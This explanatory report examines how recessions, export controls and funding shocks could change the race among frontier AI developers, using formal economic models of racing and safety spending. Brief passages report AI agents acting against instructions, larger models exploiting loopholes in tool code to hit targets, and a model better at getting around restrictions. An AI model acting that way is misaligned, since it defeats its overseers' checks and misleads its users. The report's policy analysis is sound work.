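# How economic and geopolitical shocks could change the race among frontier AI developers

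## What is the AI race, and how could a shock change it?

The AI race is the competition among a small number of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, to build the most capable artificial intelligence. These companies are called frontier developers because they train AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. The competition is a race because each company gains from being ahead of its rivals, and so has a reason to move faster than it otherwise would.

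Safety spending is the money, staff and compute (chips, data centres and electricity) that developers use to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It covers testing, monitoring and alignment research, which is work on making systems do what their makers intend. Chips running safety tests can't train the next model at the same time, so many people worry that racing leads developers to spend less on safety.

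A shock is a sudden change in money, demand, supplies or government policy that comes from outside the race. Examples include recessions, wars, a collapse in AI investment, and new export controls, which are government rules that forbid sales to foreign buyers or require a license for them. Nobody has directly measured how a shock affects the AI race. The evidence comes from formal models of racing, studies of how companies in other industries behaved in bad times, and the AI developers' own record, which is short and mostly covers a boom.

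### Who is racing, and on whose money

Where a developer gets its research money largely decides which shocks can hurt it.

Google, Meta and SpaceX can draw on other businesses to fund AI. Google, which makes the Gemini models, belongs to Alphabet, whose cash comes from Search, YouTube and cloud computing. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reported that Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 121% of its cash from operations, and that it sold notes and new shares to cover the difference. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pays for AI with advertising revenue. It released its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, only in October 2026, and Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, found that its free cash flow was also slightly negative. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, develops the Grok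 models in a division now called "Super Intelligence". It also owns Starlink, a profitable satellite internet service, and leases computing capacity to two competitors, Anthropic and Google, as Gerut (2026) noted in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) shows that the division's capital spending in the third quarter was more than twice its revenue.

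OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund them. Both have large and growing sales, but outside investors pay for much of their expansion. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised a reported $11 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Anthropic, the maker of Claude, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) in October and listed on the stock market a few weeks later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) and counted $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand before the share sale. Some of the investors are also competitors. Fortune (2026) put Google's stake in Anthropic at roughly 14% and Amazon's in the mid-to-high teens.

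China's leading developers combine these sources with state funding. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are large internet companies that can subsidise AI from other lines of business, although Alibaba and Tencent now have negative cash flows, according to *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). The best-known start-ups are DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* lists Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the state-owned carrier China Mobile among the backers of DeepSeek's latest round, which valued the company at about $92 billion. Moonshot took investment from Beijing and Shanghai state funds in the spring, according to Cheng (2026), *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*. Much public money comes through government guidance funds, which steer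 state capital towards industrial goals (ChinaTalk, *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*). "State-supported" describes these start-ups better than "state-owned". WireScreen (2026) traced the shareholders of five of them and found a different mix of founders, technology companies and the state in each.

Chinese developers remain short of money despite state support. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts the country's AI build-out at 15–20% of the American level. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

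### Pace, closeness and the safety share

People who say that a shock would "slow the race" may mean that the world's best model would improve more slowly, that the gap between rivals would widen and put less pressure on the leader, or that developers would devote a larger share of their resources to safety. These outcomes don't necessarily occur together.

Two hypothetical developers spend $20 billion and $10 billion a year, each putting 5% of its budget into safety. A shock that halves both budgets slows progress at the frontier. The larger developer still spends twice as much as the smaller one, and safety's share stays at 5%, but their combined safety spending falls from $1.5 billion to $0.75 billion. If the shock halves only the smaller budget, the frontier advances about as fast as before and the leader pulls further ahead, which gives it more room to be careful, whether or not it uses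 that room. If both developers instead lose only 5% of their budgets and take all of it from safety, the pace and the gap stay the same, but safety spending falls to zero.

Safety depends on how fast capabilities advance as well as on budgets. When progress slows, safety researchers have more time to study each generation of models, so a smaller team might keep up better than a larger one did during the boom.

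Closeness is the hardest of these to measure. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts the developers whose models offer the best performance available at their price. That number rose from two to eight in three years, and a model typically keeps this status for only a few months. But a cheap model can be the best at its price and still be far less capable than the leading models, so the count probably overstates how many developers are level at the top.

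### Four channels

A shock can change each developer's resources, the number of rivals, the reward for being first, or the patience of funders. One shock often changes several of these at once.

A shock could most obviously change the race by changing the resources developers have. Companies cut their advertising in a recession, which would reduce Alphabet's revenue. Search and related products brought in about half of its $127.6 billion third-quarter revenue, based on figures in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). With less revenue, Alphabet would have less to spend on chips and researchers, or would have to borrow more.

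A jump in electricity prices could change the number of rivals. A company that owns its data centres and has other income can wait for prices to fall, but a start-up that rents its compute may run out of money or sell itself to a larger company. According to the OECD brief, the energy and supply disruptions of 2026 may favour a few firms that own their AI infrastructure. So far, in China at least, the number of rivals has been going up. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reported in October that three big companies from other parts of the technology industry had started to develop their own large language models.

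A shock can raise the reward for being first without changing any developer's budget. If a war scare led a government to promise its biggest contracts to whichever developer had the strongest model, every developer would have more to gain from leading and more to lose from a delay. Some American officials already put speed ahead of caution. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth's view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

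Patience is how long investors and governments will wait for a return. Economists express it as a discount rate, which is how much less someone values a gain for each month or year of waiting. OpenAI raised $11 billion in its November round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first seeking $1.4 trillion, according to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. Days before the deal, Tangermann (2026), in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall*, described the company as falling short on its fundraising. Investors who are growing less patient may want revenue this year more than a better model in three years, and that can change what a developer works on even if they keep funding it.

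Governments can also lose patience or run short of money. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* reports that Chinese provinces and cities created an average of 238 venture funds a year from 2013 to 2018, but only 115 a year since 2019. The Stanford researchers attribute the drop to a slower economy and stricter rules on what the funds may buy. The funds' money comes largely from taxes, land sales and contributions from state companies, so state backing protects a Chinese developer from a recession less than it might appear to.

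### Short or lasting, shared or not

How long a shock lasts can matter more than how severe it is. If investors stopped buying shares and bonds, Anthropic could live on its cash for six months but not for years, since by Mowshowitz's estimate it has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of compute. But a long shock also gives people time to find ways around it. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, describes Chinese adaptation to American export controls as "institutionalized", so that each further tightening achieves less.

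A shock's effect also depends on whether it hits every developer. Meta took a $10 billion charge in the third quarter of 2026 to settle claims that its products harm young people. On the day it announced its results, a judge in New Mexico ordered it to pay another $25 billion over an old privacy scandal, a ruling Meta plans to appeal. Penalties like these mainly affect how close Meta is to its rivals, and the frontier can advance without Meta. A worldwide chip shortage would mainly affect how fast the frontier advances.

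A shock to one developer can also hurt others, because they depend on one another. If SpaceX had to stop building data centres, Anthropic and Google could lose capacity they were counting on. A shock to all developers can hurt some more than others, because they get their money in different ways. If capital markets closed to everyone at once, OpenAI would be in trouble well before Google.

### Is it a race at all?

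Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson, two American law professors, think the word "race" does damage. They are criticizing the idea of a national race against China, but much of their argument also applies to companies. A race has a finish line, and they see none in AI, because no country can make a temporary lead permanent without conquering its rival. They add that users switch easily between models, so a company that comes first does not secure customers for long.

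Their best argument is that knowledge leaks. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, and kept quiet about the method. Competitors could tell from the release alone that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version, R1, four months later. Followers can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has documented campaigns in which three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. On this view, a leader that speeds up may just speed up its competitors too.

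Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last. The makers of stealth aircraft and of the most advanced chip-printing machines have stayed ahead for decades because their advantage lies in factories and in skills that nobody can copy from a paper. They doubt that a small lead would compound through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, because returns to research usually diminish and hardware and electricity would become the bottleneck.

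Much of this is right about the market so far, and it fits the OECD's finding that places at the frontier last only months. Yet the same brief lists reasons why leads could harden, including data from users, the cost of switching supplier and models that improve themselves. At least one frontier developer is planning on leads hardening. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, and that it will not slow down on its own. Companies list every conceivable danger in such filings, so this is poor evidence that leads will compound. It is much better evidence of what Anthropic believes it is competing for, which matters because developers' beliefs drive the race.

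Leading developers also already seem to earn more. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) compares the six firms' estimated $11 billion in revenue with $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Capability explains only part of that gap. On one day in September, outside services handled about 75% of the traffic to GLM-5, a freely downloadable Chinese model, on the OpenRouter marketplace, and its developer may have earned nothing from that traffic.

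Some of the worry about racing depends on there being a finish line. This is true of formal models in which the first developer to reach some decisive capability takes the whole prize, and of the fear that a developer close to defeat will drop all caution in a last attempt to win. If Arbel and Tokson are right that there is no finish line, such results apply only to the extent that developers and governments believe in one. That is a large exception, and Arbel and Tokson themselves worry that talk of a race could create one.

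Most other arguments require only that being ahead brings an advantage. That advantage can explain why a developer hesitates to slow down alone, or why a government at war might press its companies to move faster. Other claims do not depend on a race at all. A company short of cash may cut its safety team even if no competitor is trying to catch up, and weak companies fail in a crisis in any industry.

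If followers learn from what the leader releases, a shock that slows the leader will slow them too, and a shock that hits only a follower may set it back less than you would expect from its lost budget.

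## Do scarcer money and chips make racing developers safer?

When money or chips run short, developers do less capability research and less safety research. A shortage could therefore lower risk by making AI systems less capable, or raise it by leaving them poorly tested. In one economic model, the outcome depends on how quickly safety gets harder to achieve as AI improves, while in another it depends on how many developers are racing.

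### When compute gets more expensive

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy compute at a price r per unit. A chip shortage raises r directly. A credit squeeze has much the same effect, because it makes raising money to buy chips more expensive.

Each developer uses X_p units of compute to improve its AI's performance and X_s units to make it safe. Performance, p, is

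p = B·X_p^β

B is the productivity of the developer's capability research, and β is how strongly performance responds to compute. If β is 0.5, a developer needs four times the compute to double its performance. Safety, s, is

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

A and α play the same roles for safety research. θ (theta) measures how much harder safety gets as performance improves. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves s unless the developer does more safety work. If θ is 0, performance doesn't affect s. θ could even be negative in markets where only safe products sell, and Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example.

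The number s is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster. Odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90% chance of avoiding one. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, so if two developers each have odds of 9 to 1, the chance that neither causes one is 81%. Jensen and colleagues also tried a version in which only the winner can cause a disaster.

A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of everyone's total performance. The winner collects a prize worth 1, provided nobody causes a disaster, and a disaster costs each developer d. In the main version each developer therefore picks X_p and X_s to make this as large as possible:

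σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X_s + X_p)

Here σ is the chance of no disaster, q is the developer's chance of winning, and the last term is what it spends on compute. Racing does harm in this model because when one developer improves its performance, its rivals become less likely to win, while everyone shares the extra danger.

Jensen and colleagues found that if the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ > α/β. The reason becomes clear on putting the formula for performance into the formula for safety:

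s = (A/B^θ)·X_s^α·X_p^(−θβ)

If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c, its safety odds change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). When c is below 1, α reflects the loss from doing less safety work, and θβ reflects the gain from building a weaker system, which is easier to make safe. If θ > α/β, the gain exceeds the loss, and scaling down makes the developer safer.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold for θ is 1. A developer has safety odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, and halves both kinds of compute. Its performance falls by 29% whatever θ is. If θ is 1.5, its safety odds rise by about 19%, to 10.7 to 1, and its chance of avoiding a disaster rises to 91.5%. If θ is 0.5, its safety odds fall by about 16%, to 7.6 to 1, and its chance of avoiding a disaster falls to 88.3%.

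This example shows only returns to scale, meaning what happens when a developer shrinks everything by the same proportion. It is not an equilibrium of the model, because developers facing a higher price would also change how they split their compute. For two identical developers in the main version, the conditions for the best split work out to

X_p/X_s = (β/α)·[(1 + s)/(2 + 4d) − θ]

The price does not appear in this formula, so it affects the split only by changing s. The safer the developers are, the more of their compute they put into performance. This makes the change in safety smaller but does not reverse it, at least when θ is positive. With the same numbers as before and d set to zero, doubling the price of compute raises the odds by about 10% if θ is 1.5 and lowers them by about 11% if θ is 0.5.

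The share of compute that goes to safety falls from about 22% to 20% when the systems become safer, and rises from about 18% to 20% when they become more dangerous. So a developer that cuts safety's share of its budget in a downturn may still be building safer systems than before, and protecting that share doesn't guarantee safer systems.

### When only one developer's costs change

Few shocks raise everyone's costs equally. Jensen and colleagues also held one developer's compute price fixed and varied the other's. As the second developer's compute gets cheaper, safety at first declines, unless θ is low. If the price keeps falling, the chance of avoiding a disaster rises towards 100%, because the first developer can hardly compete and the second can stop worrying about performance and spend heavily on safety.

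An energy crisis that raised costs for start-ups renting their compute but spared Google might therefore make Google more careful, but only if Google's advantage were very large. Conversely, a shock that reduces a dominant developer's advantage can make a disaster more likely by bringing its rivals back into contention.

Safety is nearly perfect at the end of the curve only if the prize is fixed. A developer that values more capable AI for its own sake, or wants it sooner, will keep spending on performance after its rivals have dropped back.

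A crisis that spares the most careful developer may not make the race safer. Jensen and colleagues modeled this by giving one of two developers compute at half the price. When the developers disagreed about how bad a disaster would be, helping the more worried one was often worse for safety than helping its rival. The less worried developer cut corners to keep up, and the careful one couldn't always compensate. Helping the careful developer was reliably better only when its rival thought safety was trivially easy, and only in the version of the model where the winner alone can cause a disaster.

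Jensen and colleagues reached these results numerically rather than by mathematical proof. To find each equilibrium, their program adjusts each developer's choices in response to the others' until no developer wants to change. They checked each claim at a finite number of settings and describe the claims as "robust observations about the model's behavior". That seems fair for the θ > α/β condition, since the algebra also suggests it, but the more intricate results about who should get cheap compute deserve less trust.

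The model also leaves out much of what happens in a crisis. Its developers can't enter or leave the race, so none goes bankrupt or buys a rival, and they choose only once. They can also buy as much compute as they like at the going price, whereas a start-up that can't raise money faces a hard limit. The example of halving everything may describe that start-up better than the equilibrium does.

### When more developers share the money

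*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) focuses on the number of developers rather than the price of compute. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which delays AGI but lowers the chance that it ends in catastrophe ("doom" in the paper).

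When more firms split the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, and doom becomes more likely. A firm with many rivals probably won't be the one that builds AGI, so its own safety work probably won't protect it. More rivals could also overtake it if it slows down.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, explains a similar effect. A developer that speeds up adds to a danger that everyone shares, but it considers only its own share of the harm, which is half with two developers and a third with three. An extra developer shrinks that share and also gives the others one more rival to take a chance of the prize from by speeding up. In Gan's scenario, two developers put 11% of their compute into capability research, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the most the model allows. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% with two developers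 to 75% with three and 81% with four.

Gan chose the settings so that three developers would arrive at 50% and 75%, and took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The direction of the effect is more informative than its size. Risk rises with the number of developers both in Gan's model, where each newcomer adds its own compute to the industry's total, and in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where the total is fixed. The claim that each developer races harder is less secure. When Gan assumed that every developer adds a fixed amount of danger, developers sometimes put less into research as their number grew, although the total risk still rose in every case with up to five developers.

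Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, building AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that succeeds, but the firms race anyway. Below that level, the expected value is positive.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, and doom means a loss of 300 for every firm. Winning is then worthwhile only if the probability of doom is below 25%. With few firms, each might spend enough on safety to keep that probability at 10%, and the winner can expect to gain 60. With many firms, the probability might be 40%, and the winner can expect to lose 60. Every firm would then prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while others continue faces the same 40% chance of doom with no prize to offset it. Its expected loss is 120, which is worse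 than 60, so each firm stays in the race. Dziuda gives this explanation in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, and the article suggests it may be why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions on it.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, it also makes doom less likely, because they spend some of the extra money on safety, but if there are more, it makes doom more likely.

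Timing probably links the two results. When AGI is worth having, firms hurry partly because they want it soon. Extra resources bring it close anyway, so hurrying gains them less and they can put more into safety. When AGI is a bad bet, they have a reason to hold back, because delay postpones a likely loss. Extra resources shorten the delay they can achieve, so holding back gains them less and they put more into speed.

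Nobody knows what the critical number is for the real industry. It depends on how much the winner stands to gain, how bad a disaster would be and how well safety spending works, all of which people dispute. The OECD's count of frontier developers has risen quickly, so the industry may already have passed the critical number.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe the model as a static race with market structure added, so its firms can't watch a rival and change course. Studying the effects of patience and the size of the leader's advantage requires a model that follows the race over time, such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

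### What a downturn would do

A downturn that reduced every developer's resources would delay more advanced AI, but it could either raise or lower risk. The direction depends on the parameter θ in Jensen and colleagues' model, and on the number of firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, where budget cuts make doom less likely only if there are many firms.

A long downturn could also reduce the number of firms. If the industry starts above the critical number, budget cuts lower the risk at first. If some developers then fail or merge, the survivors spend a smaller share of any given amount of money on speed, which lowers the risk further. But there may now be fewer firms than the critical number, in which case further budget cuts raise the risk.

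Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues measure the risk that AGI ends in doom once it arrives. The risk over the next ten years also depends on when it arrives. A downturn might make AGI somewhat more dangerous but, by delaying it, still make a disaster within the decade less likely.

A cut in spending may cause a proportionally smaller delay. Gan models the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human experts in every field. If developers put half of their compute into capability research, this period lasts 18 months. If they put in a quarter, it lasts 22.1 months, because their stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime and research output rises only with the square root of compute.

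A shock that stopped developers from adding chips could slow the frontier far more than a decision to move half of the research chips to other work. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever happens. The same equations imply that if compute stopped growing at the start of the period, full-speed research would take about 32 months instead of 18.

More time lowers the risk only if people use it to learn how to make AI safe. In Gan's model, safety knowledge builds up each month, at half the normal rate even without dedicated compute. When Gan removed safety learning from the model, slowing down only added months of living with dangerous systems. Developers that dismissed their safety researchers in a downturn would waste part of the extra time.

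Protecting safety budgets would help, but developers would offset some of the benefit by racing faster. When Gan raised safety's share of compute from 5% to 25% for every developer, the developers increased their research share from 50% to 75%, leaving less for their customers. The probability of catastrophe fell from 75% to 53.6%. It would have fallen to 4.1% if the developers had also agreed on how fast to go.

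### How much harder does safety get as AI improves?

In Jensen and colleagues' model, whether scarcity makes developers more or less safe depends on θ, α and β. Researchers have good measurements only of something like β. Many experiments have found that performance rises with compute in a regular way known as a scaling law. Jensen and colleagues assumed that safety follows a similar law, but acknowledged that there was much less evidence for this.

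Recent evidence makes it a little more plausible that safety work in general has regular returns. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes, which are small programs that monitor a language model by reading its internal activity. They used 20 models and between 32 and a million labelled examples, and the probes' errors followed two simple scaling laws. But Wu and Wei varied the models and the number of labels, not the compute that developers spend on safety, and a probe's error rate is very different from the odds of a disaster.

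No one has measured θ directly, which would require making an AI more capable while holding safety work constant. The nearest substitute is to compare large and small models, but these comparisons have produced conflicting results.

*AM-Bench* (2026) puts AI agents in situations where they could act against their instructions or their users' interests. In OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the smallest model misbehaved 18.5% of the time, the middle one 14.3% and the largest 12.5%, so θ appears to be negative there, with capability improving safety. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) also found that larger models were safer among 18 open models that planned physical tasks, but safety improved less than half as fast as planning ability. Most of the safety improvement came from larger models producing more workable plans, while their tendency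 to choose safe plans hardly changed.

Other comparisons point the opposite way. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes 13 models that researchers trained on insecure computer code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The larger models tended to deteriorate more, although the pattern came mostly from a few very large ones. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) has examples that point each way. Some larger models read the source code of their tools and used loopholes they found there to hit a target, while a smaller model ran the tool and accepted the result. Other larger models identified what a shortcut would lead to and refused to take it.

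Even if the comparisons agreed, they would mostly measure how often an AI misbehaves. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, and those odds also depend on how much damage the AI could do. An AI that misbehaves half as often but can do ten times the damage is probably not safer.

In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also more capable than any earlier one and better at getting around restrictions. In the system card, the safety document published with the model, Anthropic said Mythos Preview probably posed the "greatest alignment-related risk" of any model it had released, as quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*.

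Anthropic presumably put more into both capability and safety for Mythos Preview than for its earlier models. If the danger grew anyway, that is what we would expect if θ were above α/β, in which case scarcer compute would make developers safer. The evidence is weak because it rests on one company's judgment of one model, and because people also let Mythos Preview work with less supervision, which the formula leaves out. Anthropic's later ratings don't help much. It rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment "low" instead of "very low" for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, but the reason it gave was uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, not greater capability. It had already discussed that reason in a risk report in August 2026.

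The value of θ is probably low for everyday misbehaviour and higher for catastrophes, so scarcer compute might produce AI that makes more small mistakes but is less likely to cause a very large one.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) comes closest to measuring the relationship directly. It examines how fast the work of correcting each kind of risk grows as models get larger. Scaling up helps if the exponent for that growth is below 1. In a simulated example, the fastest-growing risk has an exponent of 1.15, so correcting it eventually uses up all the gains from scale. Measuring only the models available so far in that example would give an exponent of 0.91, wrongly suggesting that safety was keeping up. Estimates of θ from today's smaller models could be too low for the same reason.

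## Do impatience, a bigger prize or falling behind make developers race harder?

A shock can change how much developers want to win as well as what they can afford. Economic models suggest that developers race harder when winning is worth more compared with coming second. Impatience can make them race harder or less hard, depending on whether the rewards of racing or its dangers come later. There is only weak evidence on whether falling behind makes developers race harder, and it comes mainly from one experiment with paid volunteers.

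### When the danger comes later

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a second model by Fudenberg and Koh, has two firms that each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race) and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, and determines how capable an AI can be without danger. The hazard, or chance of a disaster per unit of time, is zero up to that threshold. Beyond it, the hazard is positive and may grow as the leading firm's AI gets further ahead of safety research. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

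Until then, a firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's improves. Since α is larger than β, two firms that improve together both earn more. They can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the safety threshold.

The outcome depends on λ (lambda), the constant hazard that would harm the firms as much as the changing hazard they face in a race.

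- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

A racing firm gains 1 − g more capability per unit of time than a pacing firm. If both race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by only (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's progress takes away part of the gain. Below the lower limit, this extra growth outweighs the hazard, so the firms would race even if they trusted each other. The upper limit is higher because a firm that slows down alone loses the full (1 − g)α in profit growth. Between the limits, each firm would prefer that both pace, but will race if it expects the other to.

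In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and λ is between them at 0.9. Pacing together is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit, and racing together is worth 0.345. But a firm that is slightly ahead gets only 0.340 if it slows down until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing.

The discount rate doesn't appear in either limit and matters only through λ. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, λ equals that hazard, and impatience makes no difference. If the hazard grows during the race, an impatient firm gives less weight to the worst danger because it comes later. In the example, the hazard grows in proportion to the distance, and the discount rate is 3 per unit of the model's time (not an annual interest rate). Lowering the rate to 2 raises λ to about 1.12, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.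 Raising it to 7 lowers λ to about 0.47 and makes racing the only equilibrium.

A financial crisis might make firms less patient by making capital more expensive, since a company that must offer investors a higher return should discount future profits more heavily. This is an inference, because the model has no capital market. The model also treats speed as free, while real developers spend enormous sums on it. Expensive capital makes that spending harder to justify, which would counteract the push from impatience to race harder.

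Slower safety research also favours racing. With a constant hazard of 0.6, cutting g from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the lower limit from 0.5 to 0.75, and pacing stops being an equilibrium. A crisis that slowed safety research could therefore give firms a reason to speed up.

Secrecy has a similar effect. If a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, the rival can speed up unnoticed and build a lead before anyone responds. Fudenberg and Koh found that in this case, between the two limits, pacing can last only if the delay before release is short enough.

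### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

Gan splits the pressure to race into discounting, shared risk that developers ignore, and the contest for the prize. In his model a developer accepts another month's delay only if the delay removes enough danger. The minimum reduction, which he calls a hurdle, is

N·r + κ(N − 1)π

Gan uses three developers (N = 3) and a discount rate of 0.25% a month (r). κ (kappa), which measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning, is 7.5%. π, the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain, is one half.

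Discounting alone gives a hurdle of 0.25% a month. Each developer's neglect of its rivals' share of the harm triples that figure, adding 0.50%. The contest adds 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%. In other words, an extra month must reduce the accumulated hazard by 0.083. (An accumulated hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.)

At that hurdle, the developers take 18 months to cover the last stretch before AI surpasses human experts. Under a common rule that set each developer's research share to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the chance would still be 47%.

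Gan's formula for the arrival time T, in months, is

e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε·(e^(γT₀) − 1)

Here x is the share of compute that a developer puts into capability research. At the racing share x₀, which is 50%, arrival takes T₀ = 18 months. γ (gamma) is the growth rate of research capacity. At a fixed share, that capacity doubles every year. The exponent ε (epsilon) is 0.5, which means taking the square root.

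Under the common rule, x is just 0.06%, so x₀/x is about 830 and its square root is about 29. The formula then gives e^(γT) ≈ 1 + 29 × 1.83 ≈ 54, which takes 5.75 doublings, or 69 months. Developers that almost stop their research still take less than four times as long to arrive, because their compute grows almost 3,000-fold in the meantime. Companies seem unlikely to keep building data centres at that rate under such a rule, so 69 months could be much too short.

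A bigger prize makes developers race much harder. In the main scenario, the prize is worth three times what each surviving developer gets whether or not it wins. If the prize were equal to that amount, developers would put 8% of their compute into research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If it were nine times as large, they would race as fast as the model allows, with an 81% chance of catastrophe.

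In Gan's model, removing the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. Keeping the contest but making each developer count all the danger it adds lowers the chance to 33%. Competition and disregard for harm reinforce each other, because a developer that ignores most of the harm it does takes more risk for the same prize. The contest therefore accounts for about 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it first, but only 39% if he removes it second.

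The 18 months and the number of developers come from the same AI Futures Project scenario as the 75%. Gan assumed the discount rate, the size of the prize and the 50% research share, then chose κ so that developers would want to put 50% into research. The contest's 7.5% is the remainder that the other forces don't explain.

For some inputs no value of κ works:

- The full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months.
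- The chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%.
- A year's pause for safety research at the start would still leave the chance of catastrophe above about 49%.
- More than about 79% of the hazard comes from having dangerous systems in use, as opposed to training new ones.

The calibration fails for short periods because the same danger falls within fewer months, so a delay exposes everyone to more of it. It also fails at low risk, because discounting and ignored harm are enough to push research above 50% even without a contest. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 5 to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed race, so they may not be comparable. But anyone who thinks the danger is that low should give impatience more weight than Gan's main scenario does.

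A prize encourages racing only if being first helps to win it. In Gan's model, if every developer published its findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without the rule. In reality, knowledge spreads more slowly. In Gan's main scenario, a four-month lead, like OpenAI's over DeepSeek in reasoning models, multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by about 1.35, and a one-year lead by 2.5.

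### Uncertainty and the fear of coming second

A crisis makes the future harder to predict, and companies normally respond by postponing large investments that they can't reverse. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and in a year will prove to be worth either $150 million or $50 million, with equal probability. Building it today has an expected profit of zero. Waiting a year and building only after good news has an expected profit of $25 million, ignoring the cost of the delay. If the possible values were $200 million and zero, the expected profit from waiting would be $50 million. Economists call this gain the option value of waiting, and it grows with uncertainty.

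A rival can destroy that value by taking the market while the company waits. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that in a race to AGI, fear of losing the market to a rival can outweigh even fear of a global disaster.

Suppose AGI is worth V to the firm that deploys it first and nothing to the other firm. Deploying it costs I. It is safe with probability p, and otherwise each firm suffers a loss of D. The expected payoffs are

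Leader: pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: −(1 − p)D

The disaster term is the same whether a firm leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. With I = 10, p = 0.8 and D = 100, a firm would rather lead whenever V is above 12.5, but leading has a positive expected value only if V is above 37.5. Between those values the firm deploys AGI at an expected loss, like the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' crowded race. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Doubling D raises the upper end of the range to 62.5 but leaves the lower end at 12.5, so the prospect of a worse disaster doesn't make any firm less willing to lead.

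A smaller prize deters firms from trying to lead. If the follower received a quarter of the value of safe AGI, a firm would want to lead only when V was above 25.

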